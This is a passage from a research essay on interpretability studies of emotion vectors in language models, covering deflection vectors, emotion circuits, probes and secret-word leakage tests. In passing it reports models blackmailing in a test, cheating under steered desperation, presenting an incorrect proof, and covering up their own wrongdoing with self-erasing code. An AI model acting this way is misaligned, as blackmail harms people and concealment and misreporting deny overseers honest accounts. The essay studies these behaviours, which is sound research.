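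Despite these high scores, the classifier failed on ordinary documents. It responded very weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training texts. They don't rule out a lasting state that takes a more complex form. A transformer also depends less on such a state than a brain does, because attention lets it use an earlier insult whenever it becomes relevant. A model could therefore respond angrily throughout a conversation without any continuous internal anger.

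### Emotion deflection vectors

While looking for a lasting state, the researchers found something closer to the idea of a hidden emotion. They generated dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and shows another. They paired each of 15 emotions with the other 14 and collected 100 dialogues for each of the 210 combinations. In one dialogue, Cameron has missed a promotion for the third time. The introduction says he is desperate because of medical bills, but he calmly tells a colleague that the successful candidate will do well. The instructions for the dialogues prohibited any hint of the real emotion in the speaker's own words.

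For each emotion the speakers were hiding, the researchers averaged the model's activity during those speakers' lines and subtracted the overall average. The "desperate" vector should therefore reflect what the dialogues about hidden desperation have in common, whatever emotion the speakers displayed instead.

These vectors had very little similarity to the ordinary emotion vectors of the same name. The one for hidden anger was closer to the ordinary vectors for "docile" and "hurt", which an angry person might plausibly show. To check whether the new vectors were only combinations of displayed emotions, the researchers removed everything the ordinary vectors could account for, which left about 80% of each vector's length. The removed and remaining parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to that of the whole vector. About 64% of the squared length (0.8²) was therefore new,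 and about 36% was shared with the ordinary vectors.

The researchers next looked for the passages in ordinary documents that activated the vectors most. In some of the anger passages, people said they weren't angry, or that something was okay, when they had reason to be upset. In one desperation passage, a character brushed off a question by saying it was "just family stuff". Sofroniew and colleagues therefore named these emotion deflection vectors. The vectors for hidden positive emotions were harder to interpret.

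Steering gave similar results. In one example, a friend asks David, whose grandmother has just died, how she can help. Without steering, he says that he feels lost. Adding the sadness deflection vector makes him deny his sadness and say, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." Subtracting the ordinary sadness vector instead removes the sadness, and he says that he is really excited.

The most suggestive result came from conversations with the model. When users attacked it, for example by calling it useless or threatening to have it shut down, it replied calmly. The anger deflection vector was active during these replies, but the ordinary anger vector was not. When users described an injustice, such as a neighbour beating his children, the model openly disapproved and the deflection vector was inactive. The deflection vector was also inactive during neutral and calm conversations once the researchers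 had removed its overlap with the ordinary vectors.

Sofroniew and colleagues reject the interpretation that the model was angry and hiding it, partly because of the blackmail test. The anger deflection vector became active as the model drafted its coolly professional threat, but steering with this and other deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. Hidden anger that drives behaviour should have increased the rate. They think the vectors represent the fact that the situation in the text implies an emotion the speaker isn't expressing. A novelist writing Cameron's lines would keep the same fact in mind without being desperate.

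The ordinary anger vector increased blackmail only at low strengths, because at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with. A deflection vector that carried real anger might therefore also fail to produce a steady rise in blackmail, so the lack of one is weaker evidence against anger than it first appears. But the researchers' interpretation also fits the denials, and it explains why the deflection vector showed little activation when the model expressed its disapproval openly.

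Some results fit neither interpretation well. Deflection vectors also became active when users praised the model warmly. The researchers could not explain this, though they suggest that some overlap with displayed emotions may have remained after they tried to remove it. The desperation deflection vector was active while the model worked through word puzzles by trial and error, where nobody seems to be hiding anything.

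At most, these vectors show that the model represents showing anger and withholding it in different ways, which doesn't amount to a second route. To test whether the anger deflection vector restrains anger, researchers could ablate it while a user insults the model. If the replies turned angry, the vector would have been restraining an emotional response, much as some neurologists think the voluntary pathway restrains a laugh. If the replies stayed calm, the vector was probably only representing that an angry reply would have been natural.

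### Post-training as a candidate second route

Post-training is the most plausible source of a separate display route, because it teaches a model how to sound. If post-training only added such a route, it should change the model's text but leave the emotion vectors about as active as before.

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the same vectors in the base model and the finished one, just before each reply began. Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active in the finished model, and "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. The shifts were very similar for ordinary questions and emotionally challenging ones (a correlation of 0.90). When a user called the model basically perfect, for example, the base model wrote that it was flattered, while the finished model wrote that the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Vectors for happiness were less active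 in the finished model and those for unease were more active, so the internal activity had shifted in the same direction as the text.

This counts against a simple mask, but it doesn't rule out a partial one. The shifts were larger in later layers, where activity is more closely related to the tone of the coming reply. A display route would look roughly like this, with later layers adjusting an earlier response that post-training had changed less. The comparison also assumes that each vector means the same thing before and after post-training.

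The researchers warn that penalising a model in training for expressing negative emotions may leave the underlying representations in place and accidentally teach the model to conceal them. They fear that this habit could then spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. The worry is reasonable, since they had already seen desperation increase cheating without showing in the text, but they did not test it by training a model this way.

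*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes an attempt to check this in Gemma, a Google model that readily produces distressed replies when frustrated. The researchers trained it to stop by showing it pairs of replies and teaching it to prefer the better one. Its text and internal activity both suggested that the training had reduced the emotion itself, so this attempt to train away expression doesn't seem to have produced concealment. The researchers also think Gemma's incoherent breakdowns may mean it can't manage its outputs strategically when its internal emotional representations are strong. A more capable model might respond differently to the same training.

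Another way to look for a mask is to see how easily the old behaviour returns. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training three models on 450 distressed replies while letting only some of their trainable numbers change. Gemma became as distressed when 15–25% of these numbers could change as when all of them could. Qwen and OLMo, the other two models, did not. The reasoning is that a small change can bring out an existing tendency but not create one. Running the same test on the calmed version of Gemma would help show whether its distress was gone or only hidden.

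### Emotion circuits

Sofroniew and colleagues studied directions in the model's activity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the components that produce those directions. They gave a small Llama model short descriptions of everyday events and told it to reply with one of six emotions, using instructions such as "Always reply in anger". They ranked its neurons and attention heads (units within the attention part of each layer) by how strongly each one pushed the activity towards each emotion.

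Removing only the two to four highest-ranked neurons in each layer sharply weakened the internal signal for the emotion, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. The researchers then combined the most important components into a "circuit" for each emotion. When they boosted a circuit without any instruction about tone, the model's replies matched the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary steering and 99% for a plain instruction.

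The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of about 6%) but many attention heads (about 45%). This shows some separation between emotions such as anger and fear, but it doesn't show whether anger is separate from the display of anger. Wang and colleagues found every circuit by telling the model which emotion to display. This method could miss a separate route for uninstructed emotion, just as asking people to bare their teeth could miss the brain areas involved in spontaneous smiling. They also measured how removing components changed the model's internal activity, not its text.

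Boosting a circuit produced emotional replies without an instruction, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was generating the emotion internally and not just complying. But this doesn't show which route the model's ordinary emotional replies take, just as making a patient laugh with an electrode doesn't show which route an ordinary laugh takes. The circuits would be useful for a better test. If removing the anger circuit stopped the model from writing angrily on request but not from reacting angrily to an insult, that would be the first half of a double dissociation.

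Wang and colleagues' results for a second model, Qwen2.5, come close to another kind of dissociation. Instructions worked for all six emotions, with success rates of 84% to 96%. Steering succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the model resist negative emotions. If they are right, instructions can overcome resistance that blocks direct changes to the model's activity.

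A simpler explanation is that the instruction may have had a more persistent influence than steering, rather than a separate route. The researchers steered the model only at the last token of the user's message, whereas an instruction stays in the text and can affect every word of the reply. This doesn't explain why steering still worked for happiness and surprise. Steering at every token of the reply would show whether persistence makes a difference.

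### Representing an emotion and expressing it

A model's internal activity can contain an emotion that its replies rarely show. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) assembled about 400,000 short texts, most in the style of Reddit comments, and trained small classifiers to identify each text's emotion from a model's internal activity. They then had the models reply to the texts, either with no further instruction or with an instruction to be very emotional or to stay calm and composed.

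With no instruction, a small Qwen model replied angrily to only 18% of angry messages. Telling it to stay calm reduced this to 6%. Telling it to be very emotional made it reply sadly to almost everything but didn't make angry replies more common. It replied sadly to 95% of sad messages, but only 15% of its sad replies were to sad messages. Joy and surprise lay close together in the models' internal activity, yet the Qwen model replied joyfully to 81% of joyful messages and with surprise to only 17% of surprised ones.

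Zhang and Zhong conclude that a model's internal representation of an emotion is different from its policy for expressing it. But their experiment doesn't show that a model suppresses an emotion of its own, because the classifiers identified the user's emotion. A doctor who recognises that a patient is angry and answers politely isn't necessarily hiding any anger. They also found that the emotion in the user's message was still detectable hundreds of tokens into the reply. This doesn't show suppression either, since a sympathetic reply to a frightened person is about fear throughout.

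*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing two models. The similarities and differences among 21 emotions followed nearly the same pattern in both (a correlation of 0.81), but the models behaved in opposite ways on tests of how readily they complied with people. The paper concludes that the difference in behaviour arises above the shared representation of emotion. However, compliance isn't an emotional display, and comparing two models can't show whether either has separate routes for emotion and display.

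### Looking for a double dissociation

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) comes closest to the language of neuropsychology, reporting two "dissociable" mechanisms in six open models. Keeman wrote short scenes that conveyed an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. Classifiers applied to the models' activity could distinguish these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly within the first 40% of the layers. When identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed, they scored 1–7% lower than on texts that contained emotion words.

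Both abilities concern reading emotion, not expressing it. They could also depend on a single mechanism that detects emotion perfectly but makes a few mistakes in naming it, because choosing among eight emotions is harder than noticing that a text is emotional. Keeman doesn't report the opposite pattern, in which a model can name an emotion but can't detect that one is present.

Keeman also disabled layers one at a time. In the smallest instruction-trained model, disabling the attention part of any one of 12 layers seriously impaired the model's ability to name emotions in scenes without emotion words. When the words were present, only one layer was as critical. In the largest models, disabling any single layer did little or no serious damage. If larger models spread this processing more widely, a double dissociation may be harder to find in them with small lesions, even if they process emotion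 and display differently.

Later ablation work has tested whether one emotion can be separated from another, such as fear from sadness. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), researchers removed the direction for one emotion from a model's last layer while the model wrote a story about a character who feels it, then checked whether the model could still write about other emotions. Because the model always writes on request, the experiment can't separate requested emotion from unprompted emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) covers only how the vectors are arranged and did not test whether removing them would change the text.

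### Do the probes measure emotion at all?

An emotion probe is an emotion vector used as a detector. If these probes measure something other than emotion, researchers can't use them to find an emotion route.

Emotion vectors may only measure vocabulary. Stories about grief often mention funerals and empty chairs even when they don't use the word "grief". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a test that replaced the language model with a fixed list of numbers for each word, regardless of context. Averaging these lists over a story picked the right emotion out of 12 between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. So reading an emotion from a model's activity with a probe doesn't show that the model represents more than the vocabulary associated with it. This is a good objection to relying on decoding alone, but it doesn't explain why steering with the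 vectors changes how often a model cheats.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises an objection that also applies to steering. A model might represent the situation it is in, such as having few options left and being under pressure. People often describe such situations as desperate, so a vector made from stories about desperation would partly align with the model's representation of the situation. Steering with that vector could then increase cheating even if the model contains nothing that deserves to be called desperation.

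Much of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. While the model was failing at a task, its desperation vector became more active, then less active once the model found a shortcut. In one case the model settled on an incorrect proof, and its vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active as it presented the result. Peiris thinks a change of situation, from being stuck to having something to present, explains this better than an emotion does. But people also feel relieved when they wrongly believe they have solved a problem, so this case doesn't favour either explanation.

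Another finding is harder to explain by emotion alone. In tests, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and vectors for negative emotions made them less likely. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both moved the model into a cautious context.

Peiris also argues that if desperation had caused the cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the text should have looked desperate. That doesn't follow, because people often act on emotions that don't show on their faces. Peiris also overlooks the blackmail transcripts, in which the same vector produced frantic text.

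Peiris proposes that Anthropic could apply emotion probes to existing records of the model covering up its own wrongdoing. The system card describes such episodes, including one in which the model used self-erasing code. Anthropic analysed them with features that a second network had extracted from the model's activity without a list of emotions to look for. Features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion were active, but the card reports no emotion probe results. If the probes were flat while those features were strongly active, concealment would depend on something outside the emotion vectors. That would support Peiris's account and also suggest that a model can hide things without having any emotion to hide.

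### Two readings of the evidence

On the more generous reading, models have a functional analogue of the split between the voluntary and emotional pathways to the face. A desperation vector can change a model's behaviour while its text stays calm, and the model's activity differs depending on whether a speaker shows or withholds an emotion. The desperation vector is also more than an emotion concept in Adolphs's sense, because it affects what the model does.

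The more cautious reading is that the model has learned separate concepts for being angry, being in a position where anger would be natural, and denying anger. A good novelist uses all of these to write convincing dialogue. The concepts can affect the model's behaviour because it produces the assistant's words much as it produces a character's. We would then expect to find separate vectors even if the model had no lasting emotion and no second route to the text.

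I think the cautious reading explains the deflection vectors better, since steering with them mostly produces denials. Emotion vectors do have real effects, as the generous reading holds, but those effects are evidence for something like an emotion, not for two routes. Even a clean double dissociation might reflect uneven specialisation within a shared system, as it did in Plaut's damaged network.

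Gemma would be a good model in which to look for separate routes, because it produces distress without being asked and researchers can inspect and alter its internals. They could ask it to write a distressed reply, separately provoke distress with an unsolvable puzzle, and match the two replies for intensity. They could then remove, one at a time, the components that matter most for each. If every removal weakened both kinds of distress equally, requested and unprompted emotion would probably share a route. If one removal stopped only the requested distress and another stopped only the unprompted kind, the result would match the pattern in patients, some of whom lose only voluntary facial expressions and others only emotional ones.

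## What suppression tests on language models show about leakage

Nobody has yet shown that a language model has separate routes for emotion and display. If models still reveal what they are told to hide, leakage can occur where no second pathway is known. The experiments closest to this question use words instead of emotions. Researchers give a model a word, tell it to keep the word out of its writing, and check whether a reader can still detect it.

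### A secret word and a story

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested seven models from six companies. Each model was given a secret word, such as "lighthouse", "patience" or "copper", and told not to mention it or hint at it. The model then wrote a short story of about 450 words on any subject. Afterwards, the same model read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

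No story contained its secret word, yet the reader picked the right story up to 79% of the time. In a harder test, the reader saw only one story and had 20 guesses at the word.

| Model | Right story picked, writer told not to reveal the word (%) | Right story picked, writer told to avoid all associations (%) | Word named, writer told not to reveal it (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 |
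| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

Some of the traces are obvious. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. With "violin", Sonnet described a stringed instrument and a bow. The models may have treated "your secret word is violin" as the start of a game in which the story should be about violins. If so, these traces are less involuntary than they look.

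The statistical evidence is also weaker than 420 trials per model would usually provide, because the trials reuse the same few stories and so are far from independent. Holtzman and West used 15 words, which give 105 pairs of stories, and asked about both words in each pair in both orders. The result is somewhat more credible because Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet still scored between 60% and 70% with a new set of 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list.

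Telling a model to keep the word secret generally reduced the leak. When the prompt only gave the word ("Your word is violin"), accuracy was 97–100% for four of the five models tested. Adding the instruction to keep it secret lowered accuracy by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by far more for GPT-5.4, but made no difference for Opus. *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, the experiment behind the "small triangle" example, found the opposite effect in people, who referred to an object more when told to conceal it. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, though, because "Your word is violin" sounds like a request to write about violins. A better baseline would mention a violin in passing and then ask for a story.

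### Why short jokes leaked nothing

Holtzman and West also asked for jokes of about a dozen words. Accuracy was between 46% and 55% for all five models tested, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Opus's jokes barely varied with the secret, so they gave a reader little evidence of what it was. Opus told the same joke about scientists and atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and for the other four it told a joke about a library that it also told when it had no secret.

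Length alone doesn't explain the difference. Jokes with a long set-up leaked about as much as stories for Sonnet and DeepSeek, but five-paragraph essays, which were nearly as long, leaked clearly only for Llama. Unlike an essay, which has a fixed structure, a story requires the model to choose the setting, characters and events, and the secret can influence each choice.

Larger models appeared to leak more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Google's Gemma 3 went from 59% at 4 billion to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. But each model read its own stories, so the small ones may just have been bad at reading them. Reading skill does affect the results, since Opus matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time and DeepSeek only 78%. Having one strong model read all the stories would show whether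 small models leak less or are just worse at reading.

### How a word in the prompt tilts a story

Irrelevant words in a prompt can affect a model's writing even when the model has no secret and hasn't been told to keep one. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, called this semantic leakage and measured it in 13 models. For example, models told that a man likes yellow tend to say he drives a school bus.

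*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) found that a word in the prompt could leak into a model's answer even when it was about a different person. The test used prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models gave answers closer to koalas than they did without the first sentence, and four leaked more with these prompts than when both sentences were about the same person.

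Small biases of this kind add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer makes 50 independent choices of imagery in a story and normally picks the sea for 20% of them, or 10 images on average. If the word "lighthouse" in the prompt raises the share to 30%, the average rises to 15. No single image reveals the word, but a reader who compares a story written with the word in the prompt to one written without it, and picks the one with more sea images, will be right nearly nine times in ten.

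The word affects the story by the same means as everything else in the prompt, and the ban only partly cancels its effect, so this explanation doesn't require a second pathway. Holtzman and West suspect that attention is the cause, because a model has to attend to the secret to avoid it.

Holtzman and West tested this idea by telling models to focus on a decoy word instead of the secret one. With Llama, readers' accuracy for the secret fell to 51%, while they detected the decoy 71% of the time. Opus and DeepSeek shifted partway, and Sonnet hardly at all. Holtzman and West also point out that readers never named both words from the same story, as if a model could write towards only one. But chance alone would have produced only one or two overlaps, because readers named the secret in just 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9.

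### When avoidance gives the secret away

The stronger instruction told the models to write about something completely unrelated and to avoid every theme, image or word choice associated with the secret. It worked when the reader had a single story and no candidate words: the reader named the secret in 2 of 210 attempts, down from 45. Yet when the reader had to match a word to one of two stories, accuracy fell well below the 50% expected by chance for six of the seven models. Accuracy for DeepSeek was 47.5%, too close to chance to count.

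A score far below chance means that the stories still depend on the secret. If the secret word is "lighthouse" for one story and "violin" for another, the first will mention the sea less than usual, so a reader looking for the lighthouse story will tend to pick the second by mistake. With GPT-5.4 this happened 91% of the time, so anyone who knew about the instruction could reverse the reader's answers and be right just as often.

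The same invented writer shows why an absence can be informative. If sea imagery normally fills 20% of 50 independent choices, the probability of finding it at most once is

0.8⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴⁹ ≈ 0.0002.

The first term is the probability of no sea images, and the second is the probability of exactly one. A writer who avoids the sea, and lets it into only 1% of choices, would produce a story with at most one sea image about 91% of the time. So even if only one writer in a hundred were hiding a word connected with the sea, a reader who found at most one sea image could be about 98% sure that the writer was hiding such a word.

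Real stories are less revealing, because the choices in them aren't independent. Once a writer has set a story in a desert, the absence of the sea is no surprise. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet usually set its stories in a lighthouse whatever the secret was (10 or 11 of 15), but when the secret was "lighthouse" it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Three or four of the other stories had no lighthouse either, so the missing lighthouse raises the chance of picking the right story from one in 15 to one in four or five. Holtzman and West therefore overstate the leak when they suggest that someone who read all the stories could identify the secret by elimination.

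To leave no trace, the writer would have to mention the sea exactly as often as usual, which is harder than leaving it out. People face the same difficulty. If a colleague who normally jokes about the boss suddenly stops, everyone can tell that something happened.

Avoidance was hard for the reader models to use, however. When Holtzman and West told them to look for conspicuous absences, accuracy rose above chance for Grok (70%) and Opus (60%) but not for Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet or GPT-5.4. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found a similar pattern across eight models. Models that more strongly suppressed a value they had to protect also leaked more about it.

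### The banned concept inside the model

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) examined both what a model writes and what happens inside it when it has to avoid a concept. Holtzman and West looked only at the text. The 2026 study used 17 concepts and 136 writing prompts, such as "Describe an arctic environment," each in several versions. When the concept was a white bear, one version added nothing to the prompt, one asked the model to include a white bear, one banned the white bear by name, one banned it by description (a large white mammal living in arctic regions), and one banned something unrelated, such as flowers. Three experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, and a fourth repeated the first with Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

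The first experiment tested whether the concept was still recoverable from the model's activity. Simple classifiers scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for the presence of the concept. In the layer with the largest effect, the score averaged over all tokens was 0.79 with the ban and 0.16 when the concept was absent. Banning the concept by description also raised the score, from 0.14 to 0.67 at its peak.

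Much of this is unsurprising, because the ban puts the concept's name in the prompt. When Ramnauth and Scassellati measured activity only at the concept's own tokens, the score was 0.80 at layer 0, before the model had processed anything, and it was the same whether the prompt banned the concept or requested it. A ban that describes the concept instead of naming it still contains closely related words such as "arctic" and "mammal". *World Properties without World Models* showed how well a classifier of this kind can perform using associated vocabulary alone.

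Tests in which the model copies out an unrelated sentence are cleaner, because researchers can measure its activity on words that have nothing to do with the concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models not to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while they wrote the sentence. The models represented the word less strongly than when told to think about it, but still above baseline. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 open-weight models in a similar way. Its result differed from Lindsey's, according to the summary by Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They report that a banned concept was no more detectable than if nobody had mentioned it. A banned concept may therefore not stay active throughout,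 though attention could still retrieve it whenever a choice made it relevant.

Ramnauth and Scassellati's second experiment measured the model's attention to the concept's tokens. On average, this attention was slightly lower when the prompt banned the concept than when it requested the concept. Some attention heads in the middle layers attended more to these tokens under a ban, most strongly one in layer 14. Several of these heads also responded more to a ban on the concept itself than to an unrelated ban, but that comparison had only seven matched cases.

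The third experiment is the most relevant to leakage because it tested whether the banned concept influenced the text. The researchers scored how close each text was in meaning to the concept.

| Instruction | Average similarity to the concept | Texts naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 10% |
| Include the concept | 0.395 | 48% |
| Ban the concept | 0.284 | 0% |
| Ban the concept by description | 0.282 | 0% |
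| Ban something unrelated | 0.299 | 12% |

Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded texts that named the concept despite a ban, so the zeros don't mean that the model always obeyed. Under the direct ban, 375 of the 408 texts remained. In matched comparisons, that ban raised similarity by 0.012 over no instruction. This effect is small (0.23 standard deviations) and hard to interpret because, as the last row shows, telling the model not to mention flowers brought its text closer to the white bear than banning the bear did. Texts that named the bear could have raised the figure for the flower ban, but nearly as many of the texts with no instruction named it, and the flower ban still scored 0.024 higher than no instruction. Perhaps any ban changes the writing in a way that happens to raise similarity. Holtzman and West's stories are much better evidence that a hidden word shapes the text.

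Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They also didn't find the full white-bear effect, in which banning a concept would make it more recoverable than asking the model to include it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told nine open models not to mention a word, added filler text, and measured how likely each model was to produce the word next. In most models the word was more likely soon after the ban than after a long stretch of filler, though this could just mean that a recently mentioned word is easier to repeat. They then switched off attention heads one at a time. About 27% of the heads had been making the forbidden word more likely and 30% had been making it less likely, with a small number of heads in the middle layers responsible for most of the effect.

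Some attention heads make a word more likely while others make it less likely, which resembles the tug of war that Matsumoto and Hwang described for the face. But these opposing effects don't establish that the pathways are separate. For that, Mann and colleagues would also have needed to show that removing the heads that make the word more likely stopped it from leaking but left the model able to write it on request.

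### How far the comparison with the face goes

None of this is leakage in the sense used for the face, because no emotion is involved. It fits only Ekman and Friesen's wider use of the term. The nearest human equivalent is a slip in word choice, such as "small triangle". Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018) note in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* that speakers are especially likely to leak when they have little mental capacity to spare.

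An emotion is different because it pushes towards expression by itself. Someone trying not to laugh was amused before being told to keep a straight face. In the model experiments, there was nothing to hide until the researchers supplied the secret, often in the same sentence as the ban. An insult from a user is also part of the prompt, but it can provoke an angry reply without naming anger.

The traces also differ. A quivering mouth is a movement the person was trying to stop, and an onlooker can see it without comparing it with anything. A spiral staircase in a story is ordinary wording that the model produced as fully as any other, and a reader can recognize it as a clue only by comparing the story with a candidate word or another story. A brief smile may also escape because the person restrains it too late, but a model receives the ban before it writes its first word, so its control can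 be too weak or overshoot but can't be late in that way.

These experiments are better evidence about whether leakage requires a second pathway than about whether faces have one. A system can fail to hide something even though nobody has shown that it has a second pathway. Holtzman and West didn't look inside their models, though, so they can't rule out separate components. Even if a story can leak information through one route, that doesn't make it any less likely that facial expressions leak through two.

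### What an emotional version would need

A test of emotional leakage would have to provoke the emotion without naming it. A user could insult the model, then ask it to describe a kitchen and instruct it to keep the tone neutral. A reader would see this description alongside one written after an ordinary message and try to pick the one that followed the insult. Comparing the results with and without the instruction would show whether it weakened the trace of the insult, left it unchanged or reversed it.

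The reader might detect hostile vocabulary copied from the insult rather than anger. In a control condition, the user could present the same words as a quotation from a film. Researchers could also leave out the insult and steer the model with an anger vector, so that the prompt contained no hostile words for attention to retrieve. Steering would require access to the model's activations. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports emotion vectors in two suitable open-weight models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

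To test for separate routes, researchers could combine this with the removal experiment proposed for Gemma, repeating the kitchen test after each removal.

| Components removed | If the routes are separate | If they share one route |
|---|---|---|
| Those most important for requested anger | Requested anger lost, hidden anger still detectable | Both weaker |
| Those most important for unprompted anger | Requested anger kept, hidden anger no longer detectable | Both weaker |

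Removing almost anything important could worsen a model's writing and so make the trace less clear. *Centered Ablation* usefully checks for this by measuring how much removing one emotion changes stories about three others. Removing random components of the same size would also be a useful check.

Researchers could also ablate the anger deflection vector during the kitchen test. If the description stayed neutral and the reader could still pick it out, the restraint would have to come from somewhere else in the model.
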